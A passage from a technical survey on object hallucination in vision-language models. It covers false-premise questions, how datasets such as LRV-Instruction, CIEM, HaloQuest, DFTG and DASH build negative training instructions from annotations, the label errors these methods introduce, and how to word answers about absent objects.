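For the same image and lookalike, changing the form of the question lowers accuracy by about 31 points. Many of these errors occur even though the model can reject the object. When models reasoned step by step, more than two thirds of their errors on the last question came from images where the same model had correctly answered the yes/no question about the lookalike. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus concluded in its reasoning that there was no licence plate but that it had to answer anyway, and its answer placed the plate to the right of the street sign. Reasoning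 made this failure more common. For the five models tested both ways, accuracy on the last question was 60.9% without reasoning and 40.2% with it.

The size of the drop depends on how the questions are worded and graded. All the presupposing questions offer two options, such as left or right, which may put more pressure on a model to answer than an open question such as "What colour is the magazine?". Grading matters when an answer says the object is absent but gives a location anyway. Seed-2.0-Lite often did this, and its score on the last question fell from 68.6% to 54.3% when a stricter model graded the answers. A more serious problem is that none of the presupposing questions are about visible objects. A model that rejected the premise of every location question would get full marks on both presupposing sets, so a high score there could reflect automatic denial.

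Wang and colleagues also compare two Qwen3-VL models' results with their accuracy on POPE:

| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Yes/no, visible object | 98.4% | 97.7% |
| Yes/no, absent lookalike | 80.6% | 74.0% |
| Presupposing, other absent object | 81.4% | 88.4% |
| Presupposing, absent lookalike | 58.1% | 58.1% |

The drop from 89% to 58% can't be attributed to the false premise alone. The POPE figures come from another paper, and POPE uses different images, chooses absent objects differently and includes questions about objects that are present. Since half of POPE's correct answers are yes, an overall accuracy of 89% could mean an accuracy on absent objects of anywhere from about 78% to 100%. Both models' scores on presupposing questions about other absent objects fall within that range. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a presupposition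 makes an ordinary absent object harder to reject, and PVFH-Bench has no yes/no questions about those same objects that could test this. The reliable comparison is between the two forms of question about lookalikes, where accuracy falls by 22 points for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

### Telling the model to check

In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) include the positive cases that PVFH-Bench lacks. They used 120 photographs, each with an edited copy from which an object had been removed, and asked the same question about both versions. Each question was about the object's colour, number, location or state, and so presupposed that the object was there. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B answered 96% correctly when the object was there and 37% when it wasn't.

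As with the masked objects in Li and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the model seems to have information internally about whether the object is present. A linear probe of the model's internal signals for the object's name told present from absent objects 98.5% of the time on a larger set of such pairs. A probe using only the initial vectors for the words was at chance, as expected, because the question was the same for both images. The 98.5% accuracy may be partly due to traces of editing, because only the images without the object had been edited. On a second collection of edited photographs, the same probe's accuracy fell to 65% with the same decision threshold.

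Guo and colleagues then added an instruction to verify that the object was in the image and to say so if it wasn't. Accuracy on absent objects rose from 37% to 83%, but accuracy on present objects fell from 96% to 89%. Telling the model only to review the image carefully raised accuracy on absent objects to 39%. The verification instruction both asks for a check and lets the model say the object is absent, so the experiment can't show which of the two helped more.

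## Writing negative instructions from image annotations

Training a model to check for the object, rather than telling it to every time, takes thousands of negative instructions, each of which must be false of its image. The easiest way to check this is to use the labels and captions that people have already written for image collections. Liu and colleagues used such annotations in 2023 to build LRV-Instruction (LRV stands for Large-scale Robust Visual), the dataset behind the scores above.

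### How GPT-4 wrote LRV-Instruction

GPT-4 wrote the instructions from region descriptions and coordinates, without seeing the Visual Genome images. It later judged the answers the same way. For a photograph of a surfer, it received a list with lines such as "man surfing in ocean" and "there is a white surfboard here". The list also includes details not visible in the photograph, such as the photographer's name and a prediction that the photo will appear in a magazine.

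For the positive instructions, Liu and colleagues picked ten of 16 kinds of task at random for each image, such as captioning or multiple-choice questions, and asked for 20 instructions with short answers. They produced the negative instructions in three ways:

- *Nonexistent elements.* They asked for "6 misleading instructions with nonexistent elements" and for the reason why each was misleading. For the surfer, GPT-4 wrote instructions about a red bird on the surfboard, a green umbrella, a shark, some palm trees, a sunset and a second surfer.
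- *Wrong attributes.* They kept the rest of the prompt but asked for existing objects with wrong attributes. GPT-4 then asked about the surfer's pink board, which the descriptions call white, and his buzz cut, although they give him long hair.
- *Altered knowledge.* They had GPT-4 alter the captions of charts and news photographs. A caption about COVID-19 cases in Japan became one about influenza cases in France. GPT-4 then turned the false caption into a yes/no question, and the training answer was "No" followed by the true caption.

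In the first two groups, the model learns to answer with GPT-4's reason. Some of these reasons don't show that the instruction is false. One wrong-attribute instruction for the surfer describes a serene morning sky, and GPT-4's reason is that a light blue sky "does not necessarily mean it's morning". Another says he is performing a complex trick, and GPT-4's reason is that his raised arms don't imply one. Both claims could be true of the photograph. The altered captions are more reliably false because they contradict what a person wrote about the image.

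Liu and colleagues then removed answers of more than 30 words and any containing phrases like "bounding box description" or "given caption", which reveal that GPT-4 was working from text. They also removed instructions about facial expressions, which the Visual Genome descriptions don't record. Over 400,000 positive and negative instructions remained.

### The audit of 500 examples

Ten expert annotators checked a random sample of 500 examples against the images and found 91% of the instructions appropriate and 85% of the answers acceptable. At that rate, about 60,000 of the dataset's 400,000 answers would be unacceptable, or between 47,000 and 73,000 allowing for sampling error.

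The audit doesn't separate positive from negative instructions, so it can't show how many of the supposedly absent objects were really absent. Positive instructions also have bad answers. When asked whether a baby elephant was grey or brown, GPT-4 wrote that it couldn't tell "without visual data". Anyone looking at the photograph could presumably tell, so this example would teach a model to decline questions it could answer. The answer contains none of the filter phrases that Liu and colleagues list.

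They argue that most of the flawed answers still have the right structure and remain useful for training. That is reasonable if the aim is to teach the form of a reply, but less convincing for negative instructions, which are supposed to teach the model when to deny something.

### Results in 2023

Liu and colleagues trained mPLUG-Owl on the new data instead of the LLaVA data its developers had used. The table gives its accuracy before and after. GQA is a set of general questions about images.

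| Test | Original mPLUG-Owl | Tuned on LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| POPE, random | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| POPE, popular | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| POPE, adversarial | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MME, positive questions | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| MME, negative questions | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GQA | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The MME results are the most informative, because negative accuracy rose by 23 points without any loss of positive accuracy. MiniGPT4 also improved, from 0.54 to 0.68 on negative questions and from 0.53 to 0.58 on positive ones. The negative instructions can't account for all of these gains, since the whole dataset changed. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain on positive questions to a wider range of tasks. Their separate experiment with the ratio of positive to negative examples is a better test of the negative examples' effect.

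The POPE results are weaker than they look. Accuracy and F1 together imply that the tuned model rejected about three quarters of the absent objects on the random version, half on the popular version and a third on the adversarial version, which asks about the absent objects that best fit the scene. The original model's scores are also doubtful. All three versions ask the same questions about present objects, yet its published scores imply that it answered nearly 100% of them correctly on the random version and about 71% on the adversarial one.

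Later in 2023, LLaVA-1.5 nearly matched the tuned mPLUG-Owl on Liu and colleagues' own test set, where GPT-4 rated its accuracy 6.42 out of 10, against 6.58 for the tuned model. On AMBER, another hallucination test, LLaVA-1.5 did slightly better on object existence (an F1 of 0.83 against 0.81) but worse on attributes (0.64 against 0.70). The largest difference was on the HallusionBench questions whose answer is no, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.15 and the tuned model 0.47.

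Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the human descriptions with ones from GRiT, a model that finds and describes regions of an image. They dropped images in which GRiT found fewer than 15 objects, so that GPT-4 had enough information. The model trained on the resulting data scored 0.60 on GQA, against 0.64 with human descriptions. This suggests the method can work on images nobody has annotated, but GQA tests general question answering, so the scores are weak evidence of whether GRiT's omissions produced more mislabelled negatives.

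### What an annotation leaves out

An object missing from the annotations may still be in the image, which is a problem when GPT-4 writes instructions as well as when it judges answers. All six of GPT-4's reasons for the surfer photograph depend at least partly on what the descriptions don't mention. It rejects the bird because there is "no mention of any bird", and the second surfer because the list has only one man.

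The published data contain the same reasoning. In the example that Liu and colleagues chose for their project's repository, the question is whether one can see a blue teapot on a white electric stove. The answer begins "There is no mention of a teapot", which describes the annotations rather than the kitchen. Liu and colleagues report in the repository that they cleaned the dataset by hand in August 2023, but the example remains.

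The risk of a mislabelled negative depends on the object as well as on how careful the annotators were. Suppose an object is present in a share π of the images, and annotators fail to record it in a share m of those. Among the images without a label for it, the share that do contain it is

πm / (πm + 1 − π).

Suppose the annotations miss an object in 10% of the images that contain it (m = 10%). If the object is in 1% of the images, about 0.1% of the apparent negatives are mislabelled. If it is in half of them, as chairs might be in pictures of kitchens, about 9% are mislabelled. Hard negatives are therefore more likely to be mislabelled than random ones, because they use objects that often appear in that kind of scene.

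The corrected POPE labels show this pattern. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 images and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible, or dependent on how the object was defined.

| Original label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| No, random version | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular version | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial version | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all versions | 1.7% | 4.3% |
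| Yes | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the overlooked objects were hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs hidden behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases included whether a teddy bear counts as a "bear" and whether an airport vehicle counts as a "car".

The yes labels were less accurate than the no labels, usually because the image contained something similar or related to the named object. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. If developers take positive instructions from the same labels, some will teach the model to say yes to lookalikes, which is the mistake hard negatives are meant to correct.

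Correcting the labels can change model rankings substantially. InternVL2.5-26B has the highest average F1 of 17 models under the original labels but ranks tenth under the corrected ones. *SpecLook* uses a score to predict which of a system's answers are right. For one of the models tested, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one rises from 80.5% to 89.6% with the corrected labels.

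MSCOCO is a favourable case, because its annotators were supposed to mark all 80 classes in every image. Even so, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that 13.1% of the objects in a sample of 600 MSCOCO images had no label. The figure was 41.5% for KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. Both figures count individual objects, so they overstate the problem for negative instructions. If two of the three chairs in an image have labels, the annotations still show that it contains chairs, and it won't be used for an instruction that treats chairs as absent.

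Visual Genome's annotations are not guaranteed to be complete, since annotators described what they noticed, in their own words. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) counts 33,877 object classes in the dataset and notes that, with so many classes, the labels cover a smaller part of what is in each image. *GiVE* (2024) also criticises its noisy labels and poor text. The error rate for absent objects could well be higher in LRV-Instruction than in POPE, but GPT-4 was free to choose unlikely objects, such as the shark, which would lower it.

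*Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* treats unlabelled objects as a mixture of present and absent ones rather than as all absent. Its object detector did clearly better on Visual Genome with a loss based on this assumption than with the usual loss. Instruction data written from the same annotations have no such correction, so a model can best lower its loss on them by predicting whether an annotator would have mentioned the object. Annotators tend to miss small, distant and partly hidden objects, and a model may learn to answer "no" for these even when it can detect them. If the omissions were random, they would mostly make the model less certain.

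### Other ways to write negatives

The alternatives differ mainly in how they establish that the object is absent:

| Method | Evidence of absence | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a template from labels | No label | Almost none | Overlooked objects; repetitive wording |
| Have a language model read a caption | No mention in the caption | One text request per batch | Background objects that the caption omits |
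| Have people write questions | A person looks at the image | Human time for every example | Few false absences, but small datasets |
| Have a vision-language model write questions | The model looks at the image | Image requests, often several per example | Objects that the model misses or imagines |
| Check candidates with a detector | A low detection score | One more model to run | Small objects; loss of hard negatives |
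| Remove an object from the image | The edit itself | Image editing and checking | Traces of editing; remaining copies of the object |

Templates can also produce false-premise questions, such as the location questions that Wang and colleagues used in PVFH-Bench. The wording is grammatical and easy to control, but a model trained on only a few templates could learn to recognise them. Using a template also still requires knowing what is absent from the image.

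### Question pairs from captions

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *CIEM*, gave ChatGPT one MSCOCO caption at a time and asked for two sets of yes/no questions. Factual questions are about objects, attributes and actions in the caption. Contrastive questions are about things that resemble these, are easy to confuse with them or often occur with them. The prompt explicitly relies on the faulty inference that the answer should be "no" because the contrastive things are "not mentioned in the sentence".

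Their check covers the negatives separately, unlike the LRV-Instruction audit. Three reviewers examined 78,120 question-answer pairs and found errors in 4.2% of the contrastive pairs and 5.1% of the factual ones. Some captions were wrong, and others were incomplete. One incomplete caption described a green field full of people flying kites. ChatGPT asked whether there were any buildings and answered no, but the image showed buildings in the background.

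The reviewers corrected the test questions. For training, Hu and colleagues generated another 1.5 million pairs from about 110,000 images, too many to review the same way. If half of these pairs are contrastive and the error rate is the same, the training set has over 30,000 wrong denials.

They also asked ChatGPT to explain each training answer, to pretend it was looking at the image, and not to mention the caption. This avoids answers like the one about the teapot. One training answer instead reads "No, I don't see anyone sitting on the beach", although ChatGPT had not seen the image. The answer sounds better but is based on no stronger evidence, and wrong denials become harder to find by searching for telltale phrases.

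The table shows what this training did to InstructBLIP with Vicuna-7B as its language model, on the corrected test:

| Further training | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 66.2% | 79.9% |
| LLaVA instruction data | 93.9% | 61.9% | 78.1% |
| Contrastive pairs, without explanations | 44.2% | 96.9% | 70.2% |
| Contrastive pairs, with explanations | 87.9% | 84.7% | 86.3% |

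When trained with explanations, the model gained 18.5 points on negative questions and lost 5.5 on positive ones. When trained without them, it denied the presence of more than half of the things that were in the images. This failure didn't occur with a different language model, FLAN-T5 XL, which reached 86.5% accuracy on positive questions and 77.4% on negative ones without explanations. The test questions came from the same procedure as the training questions, so these gains may not carry over fully to other questions. Accuracy on VQA v2 fell from 76.6% to 74.4%, though the LLaVA data had lowered it almost as much.

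### Questions written by people

In *HaloQuest*, Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024) avoided the gap in the annotations by having crowd workers look at the images and write two questions for each, with three correct answers per question. One question had to be impossible to answer from the image, for example because it asked about something that would fit the scene but wasn't visible. The other had to be about a subtle detail with a clear answer. Workers could skip an image if they couldn't think of questions. Other annotators then looked at how existing models answered the questions, and removed or rewrote those that were too easy.

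This takes a lot of work per example. HaloQuest has 7,748 questions, about a fiftieth of the size of LRV-Instruction, and 3,002 of them have a false premise. After training on HaloQuest and VQA v2, four models answered 21% to 33% of the false-premise questions correctly, up from 1% to 16%, though they still got most of them wrong. VQA v2 alone doesn't account for the improvement, since BLIP2 scored 11.2% on the whole HaloQuest test after training on VQA v2 and 33.9% after training on both. Accuracy on VQA v2 stayed the same or rose slightly.

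People make different mistakes. The instructions suggested asking about things that are hidden or cropped out. If a cat's tail is outside the frame, the right answer is "The tail isn't visible", not "There is no tail". Wang and colleagues later sorted these questions into false premises and insufficient context, and corrected a few reference answers after comparing human and automatic scores.

HaloQuest also includes a method that takes less human work. GPT-4 and BLIP2 wrote long, sometimes inaccurate descriptions of the images, which were then split into single statements. People marked each statement as true or false, and a language model turned the results into questions and answers. The statements marked false became negative instructions, which were likely to be hard because a model had already made those mistakes.

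### Checking for absence in the image

More recent pipelines use models that take the image as input. *Ground-V* (2025), which trains models to mark the pixels that an instruction refers to, gives the generator the image and a list of labelled objects. According to the prompt, the list may be incomplete, and the model can answer "Unknown" if it can't produce a realistic absent object. Having the image as input doesn't guarantee hard negatives, though. One of the prompt's own examples uses a laptop as the absent object for a picture with an airplane, a cloud and a runway.

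*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) describes a more expensive procedure using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. One copy of o1 is given the image, names an object that would normally belong there but isn't visible, and writes an instruction that involves the object without hinting that it is missing. A second copy evaluates the result and can send it back for improvement. This should catch careless mistakes, but if the generator misses a small object in the image, the evaluator may miss it too because both are the same model.

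A detector can do this check with less work, and Alhamoud and colleagues used one to confirm the absent objects in their captions for CLIP. *NeIn* (2024), a dataset of sentences about what images lack, drew 15 MSCOCO categories for each image, scored them with the vision-language model BLIP and kept the five with the lowest scores. Objects too small or distorted for BLIP to recognise would therefore count as absent, which the researchers accepted. Taking the lowest scores reduces the number of mislabelled negatives, but it also favours objects that look unlike anything in the picture. For a photograph of a newspaper, a surfboard would score lower than a magazine, so the surfboard is more likely to end up in the data.

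A checker that misses an object that is there adds a mislabelled negative to the data, while one that sees an object that isn't there only removes a good example. Current models often make the second mistake. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) notes that models for locating a described object usually assume that the object exists, and so have trouble rejecting descriptions of absent ones. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tests ten models on pictures of familiar objects with an essential part removed, such as an aircraft without its horizontal stabiliser. The models often reported the missing part as visible. One model cropped the picture to check and, although the crop clearly showed that the part was missing, attributed its absence to the cropping. A checker like that would keep the labels fairly clean but discard many of the negatives that models most need to train on. Easier examples may not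 make up for the loss, since fine-tuning on an easier dataset brought only limited improvement on MissingBench-Verified.

Removing an object from the image gives better evidence of absence, provided that no other copy remains. The edited image is a hard negative because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the rest of the scene still suggests that the object should be there. Each edited image also comes with an original for which the same question has a real answer, as in VQA v2. But a model could learn to answer "no" whenever an image shows traces of editing, unless developers also edit the positive images, for example by removing something that the question doesn't mention.

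## Choosing which absent object or wrong attribute to ask about

A photograph of a kitchen lacks thousands of objects, and a training set can include questions about only a few of them. The answer to "Is there a giraffe?" is almost certainly no, but the question teaches the model little because the model already gives that answer. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (Hu, Tu and Sang, 2024) criticises LRV-Instruction for including such questions, citing a giraffe that GPT-4 chose for an indoor scene.

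Asking whether a kitchen image contains a giraffe has little effect on training because the model already gives yes a low probability. Suppose the model divides its probability between yes and no. When the correct answer is no, the loss is −log p(no), and its derivative with respect to the score for yes minus the score for no is p(yes). If the model gives yes a probability of 1% for the giraffe and 80% for a missing microwave, the gradient is 80 times as large for the microwave question. Experiments are needed to tell whether training on that question also corrects the model's answers about other kitchens.

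### Five questions about one kitchen

Suppose the photograph shows a stove, a sink, a refrigerator, a steel kettle and a red towel, but no people or microwave. The answers in the table are guesses at what a typical untuned model would output.

| Rule for choosing | Question | Likely answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | Is there a giraffe? | No | Teaches little |
| Frequent object | Is there a person? | Usually no | The same few objects come up for every image |
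| Co-occurring object | Is there a microwave? | Often yes | One may be there without a label |
| Object from the model's own caption | Is there a knife block? | Yes | The model may be right |
| Wrong attribute | Is the kettle red? | Sometimes yes | Colours can be borderline |

The first three rules are POPE's, and developers can also use them for training. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes using all three to pick absent objects when fine-tuning CLIP.

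Simple counts of which objects appear together have a drawback, because people appear with almost everything. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) instead ranks pairs of objects by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the share of images that contain both. If 2% of all images contain a microwave but 30% of those with a stove do, the PMI is log 15, or about 2.7. If people are equally common with and without a stove, it is zero. The models tested did well on present objects and random absent ones, and worse on absent objects chosen by PMI.

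### DFTG: questions from a model's own captions

Co-occurrence gives every model the same questions. Hu, Tu and Sang's method, DFTG (Diagnose First, Then Generate), writes a different set for each model:

1. The model captions an image in response to "Describe the image in detail."
2. GPT-3.5 extracts the objects from the caption with their attributes and quantities, such as one white airplane.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any object named in text, looks for each of them in the image.
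4. If the detector finds no instance of an object, DFTG treats the object as invented. If it finds an airplane but no "red airplane", DFTG treats "red" as a wrong attribute.
5. Templates turn the results into questions and answers, such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and "No, there is no dog in the image." Correct details become positive examples, and the detector's boxes supply questions about positions and relations.

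This method produced 79,000 instructions for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl from 2,000 MSCOCO images. It can only find objects that appear in a model's captions, so it misses any that the captions would leave out but that would get a "yes" answer if the model were asked about them directly.

Li and colleagues also mined captions in their 2025 paper, which covered models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. For the LLaVA-1.5 models, they collected 12,000 captions containing invented objects and trained the models to unlearn those objects, without writing questions about them.

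### Do models invent different objects?

DFTG is worth the extra effort only if models differ in what they invent. Hu and colleagues compared lists of the most frequently invented objects, including those that GPT-4 had chosen for LRV-Instruction. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) measures how similar two ranked lists are, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

| Lists compared | Shared objects in the top 20 | RBO |
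|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, all images | 45% | 0.21 |
| MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl, kitchens | 45% | 0.35 |
| MiniGPT-4 and GPT-4 | 40% | 0.31 |
| mPLUG-Owl and GPT-4 | 20% | 0.11 |

The two models seem to hallucinate different objects. "Cloud" and "sky" top MiniGPT-4's list, and "people" and "car" top mPLUG-Owl's. But GPT-4's choices are about as good a guide to what MiniGPT-4 hallucinates as mPLUG-Owl's hallucinations are.

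Some of the differences may not be real. GPT-4's list has "man", "woman" and "boy" as separate entries, which would lower its overlap with a list that has "people". A detector that draws boxes around objects may also miss a visible sky. Without lists from the same model on two samples of images, one can't tell how much overlap to expect by chance.

Mining also depends on a model repeating its errors on new images. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026), which uses past errors as examples in the prompt, found that exact confusions, such as mistaking a song sparrow for a fox sparrow, often recur in image classification. In visual question answering, only 3.0% of wrong answers repeated an earlier confusion exactly, though the wrong answers were closer in meaning to the right answer than random answers were. Mined questions would therefore have to correct a group of related mistakes to be useful.

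### DFTG's results

The table gives mean accuracy over the three versions of POPE:

| Training data | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.78% | 58.43% |
| LRV-Instruction | 69.68% | 65.27% |
| DFTG | 75.81% | 66.98% |

DFTG beats LRV-Instruction by 6.1 points for MiniGPT-4 and 1.7 for mPLUG-Owl. If the mismatch between GPT-4's choices and the models' own hallucinations were the main problem, we would expect the larger lead for mPLUG-Owl, because its hallucinations match those choices least.

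The averages also hide a loss on present objects. Hu and colleagues don't report positive and negative accuracy, but one can calculate them from accuracy and F1. Their F1 scores fit the design of POPE only if "no" counts as the positive class. On that reading, most models' accuracy on present objects is nearly the same in all three versions, as it should be when the questions are the same. For the adversarial version, this gives:

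| Training data | MiniGPT-4, positive | MiniGPT-4, negative | mPLUG-Owl, positive | mPLUG-Owl, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21% | 82% | 90% | 19% |
| LRV-Instruction | 75% | 59% | 78% | 45% |
| DFTG | 63% | 84% | 54% | 73% |

Compared with LRV-Instruction, DFTG makes MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl better at rejecting absent objects but worse at recognising present ones. After DFTG, mPLUG-Owl answers "no" when asked about nearly half of the objects that are present. The large gains on AMBER's existence questions, from 57% to 89% for MiniGPT-4 and from 22% to 77% for mPLUG-Owl, don't rule out a general shift towards "no", because the published accuracy and F1 imply that the correct answer to all of those questions is "no".

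In a fairer comparison, Hu and colleagues took 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples from LRV-Instruction and generated the same number of targeted examples for MiniGPT-4 from the same images. The targeted set gave better results on POPE and AMBER, so neither the amount of data nor the choice of images explains the whole advantage. The wording might still explain it, because DFTG uses the same existence template as POPE, while GPT-4 wrote the LRV-Instruction examples in many forms. In the main experiment, the targeted data had the further advantage of using MSCOCO images, as POPE does. Isolating the effect of object choice would require comparing targeted objects with random or co-occurring ones, using the same images and templates.

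Hu and colleagues also trained MiniGPT-4 on existence questions alone. This raised its F1 on adversarial POPE from 62.8 to 71.7, while training on all four question types raised it to 75.8. On AMBER, adding the other three types improved existence by about six points (87.3 to 93.2), but attributes (63.1 to 64.2) and relations (52.4 to 53.3) by only about one point each. If training on attribute and relation questions taught those skills, the larger gains should have been there. More training data, or a stronger tendency to say no, could explain this pattern.

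### Searching for images that mislead a model

DFTG starts with an image and finds objects that the model invents. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, start with an object and find images in which the model wrongly affirms it. A language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. In one version of the method, these descriptions serve directly as search queries. In the other, an image generator starts from them and adjusts its input to minimise

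−log p_VLM("Yes" | image, question) − log(1 − p_det(object | image)).

The first term is small when the vision-language model identifies the object as present, and the second is small when a detector does not detect it. DASH then uses the generated images to search a web-scale collection for similar photographs. It keeps those in which the model identifies the object as present but the detector does not, then searches for more like them.

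The generated images led to 221,700 photographs for PaliGemma, an open model, and the text descriptions led to 99,300. Some errors would be hard to guess from which objects usually appear together. PaliGemma wrongly reported leopards in photographs of beads, and a LLaVA-NeXT model wrongly reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs.

The same photographs show more directly how model-specific the errors are. Of the photographs found for PaliGemma with text queries, 49% also misled LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna as its language model, 26% misled the version with Llama, and 9% misled Llama 3.2-VL. Part of this variation reflects how readily each model answers yes, since LLaVA-NeXT with Vicuna also recognised the most objects that were present.

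For each object, Augustin and colleagues then fine-tuned PaliGemma on 200 misleading photographs and 400 that contained the object. On DASH-B, a balanced test with separate images of this kind, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, with gains on both positive and negative questions. Accuracy on POPE fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.4%. These results show that mined images can help, but the study did not compare them with randomly chosen negatives, so it is unclear whether mining was necessary.

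*LPOI* (2025) makes its own hard images by masking an object. It keeps an example only if the model Idefics2-8B then hallucinates. Otherwise, it masks a different object.

### Mined errors often have wrong labels

When a model says yes to an object labelled absent, either the model or the label is wrong. Suppose a share e of the "absent" labels are wrong, and the model says yes to a share r of the objects that are really there and a share h of those that aren't. Among its apparent errors, the share with wrong labels is

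er / (er + (1 − e)h).

Suppose 2% of the objects labelled absent are actually present (e), and the model says yes to 90% of present objects (r) and 5% of absent ones (h). If we mine the questions where the model wrongly says yes according to the labels, 27% of them will have wrong labels. If the model improves so that h falls to 1%, the share rises to 65%. Mining with a better model therefore yields a higher proportion of wrong labels, unless the labels improve as well. When the model clearly sees the object, it gives yes a high probability, so the loss from a wrong "no" label is large and that example has the strongest effect on training.

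In real data, too, wrong "no" labels are concentrated among the questions a model answers "yes". Augustin and colleagues checked 137 POPE questions that PaliGemma answered "yes" but whose label was "no". The object was present in 25.5% of cases and the answer was ambiguous in another 22.6%, whereas *RePOPE* found only 1.7% of all POPE's "no" labels to be wrong. DASH's strict detector threshold helps reduce these errors. In a sample of its photographs, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

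Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, found a worse problem with a more recent model, Qwen3-VL-8B. They generated 2.5 million pairs of yes/no questions from MSCOCO and GQA annotations. The two questions in a pair are about the same image and have opposite answers because they differ in one detail, such as whether the drape they mention is white or purple. The model failed at least one question in 22.2% of the pairs. One of the two researchers checked 100 failures by eye and found 45 real errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. Labels were wrong in 10 of the 20 attribute pairs and 9 of the 20 object pairs.

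To filter the failures, they had three other models answer each question from the image without seeing the label. A pair stayed in the data only if the majority agreed with the label on both questions. On the 100 checked failures, the filter kept 30 of the 45 real errors and one of the 37 wrong labels, but it had been calibrated on these same cases. Across 45,430 failures, it kept 33% overall and 25% of those about object existence.

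### What selecting failures adds

Qi and Wang also ran the control that the DFTG and DASH experiments lack. They trained one copy of the model on pairs drawn at random, regardless of whether it had failed them, and filtered in the same way. Each training set combined 12,000 pairs with 12,000 general instructions. The first column below gives results on new failures, and the second gives results on 747 pairs drawn regardless of failure and labelled by a person. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

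| Training pairs | New failures | Pairs drawn regardless of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.4% |
| Failures, unfiltered | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Random pairs, filtered | 73.4% | 92.0% |
| Failures, filtered | 82.8% | 92.4% |

Filtering matters much more than selecting failures. Without filtering, training on failures leaves the model worse on ordinary pairs than it was before. In a comparison of single training runs, selecting failures instead of random pairs added 8.5 points on a separate set of failures but only 0.8 on ordinary pairs (95% interval −0.8 to 2.5). The model had also failed 22.9% of the pairs in the random set.

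Most of the gain on ordinary pairs came from spatial relations, where accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.8%. Accuracy on object existence rose only from 95.9% to 96.6%. A current model may have little left to learn from plain "Is there a…?" questions about ordinary photographs, however well developers choose the objects.

Selecting failures also had two drawbacks. First, failures tend to involve the same objects and wordings, so a model can learn the answers without the image. When Qi and Wang replaced the images with black ones, the model trained on failures still answered 35.3% of the object-existence failure pairs correctly, while the model trained on random pairs answered 3.3% correctly. Second, few of the selected failures were negated questions about absent objects, such as "Is there no toaster?", and accuracy on these questions fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. On the subset that asked only about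 existence, the model trained on random pairs, which included many such questions, stayed at 96.0%. This is a reason to keep some negatives that the model already answers correctly.

### Attributes that are nearly right

Wrong attributes allow finer control over difficulty than absent objects. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) trains a model to mark the part of an image that an instruction describes. Its negative instructions are requests for plausible absent objects, such as a wine glass on a dinner table that has none, or for present objects with a wrong attribute, such as a wooden chair when the chair is metal. In a published example, the trained model also handles a request for a tiger in a picture of zebras better than before, although its training data had no mismatches that obvious. *FINER* (2026) also focuses on fine-grained negative questions.

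In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) tested near misses as wrong options in multiple-choice questions. For a colour, the near option is the colour of another object in the image and the far option is an unrelated colour. For a count, the near option is off by one and the far option by two. Training raised overall accuracy from 53.0% to 59.8% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, but produced no significant gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B or Idefics2-8B. For LLaVA-1.5, training on the correct answers alone gave 51.3%, and adding loss terms that contrasted them with the wrong options gave 51.5%, so the near misses had no measurable effect.

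All of these questions were about objects in the image. After training, LLaVA-1.5's share of yes answers on adversarial POPE rose from 43% to 62%, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Training a model to choose between attributes doesn't replace training it to reject absent objects, and may make yes-bias worse.

Near misses are also more likely to be ambiguous. When labelling the ordinary pairs, Qi and Wang's annotator could not answer at least one question in 24% of the object pairs, 30% of the attribute pairs and 41% of the spatial pairs. For the steel kettle, "Is the kettle grey?" is a poor negative because people could reasonably disagree about the answer. "Is the kettle red?" has a clear answer, but the red towel still makes it harder than asking about a colour that appears nowhere in the kitchen.

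## What the model is taught to reply when the target is absent

A negative instruction also needs an answer for the model to learn. Suppose a photograph shows a grey cat asleep on a sofa, and the training question is "What colour is the dog?". Developers can choose from at least four target answers that don't invent a dog:

| Target answer | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare "no" | No. | Something is wrong, but not what |
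| Denial that names the false part | There is no dog in the picture. | Which assumption is false |
| Denial with a correction | There is no dog in the picture, but there is a cat on the sofa. | Which assumption is false, and what they may have meant |
| Statement that the question can't be answered | This question cannot be answered from the picture. | No answer is coming, but not why |

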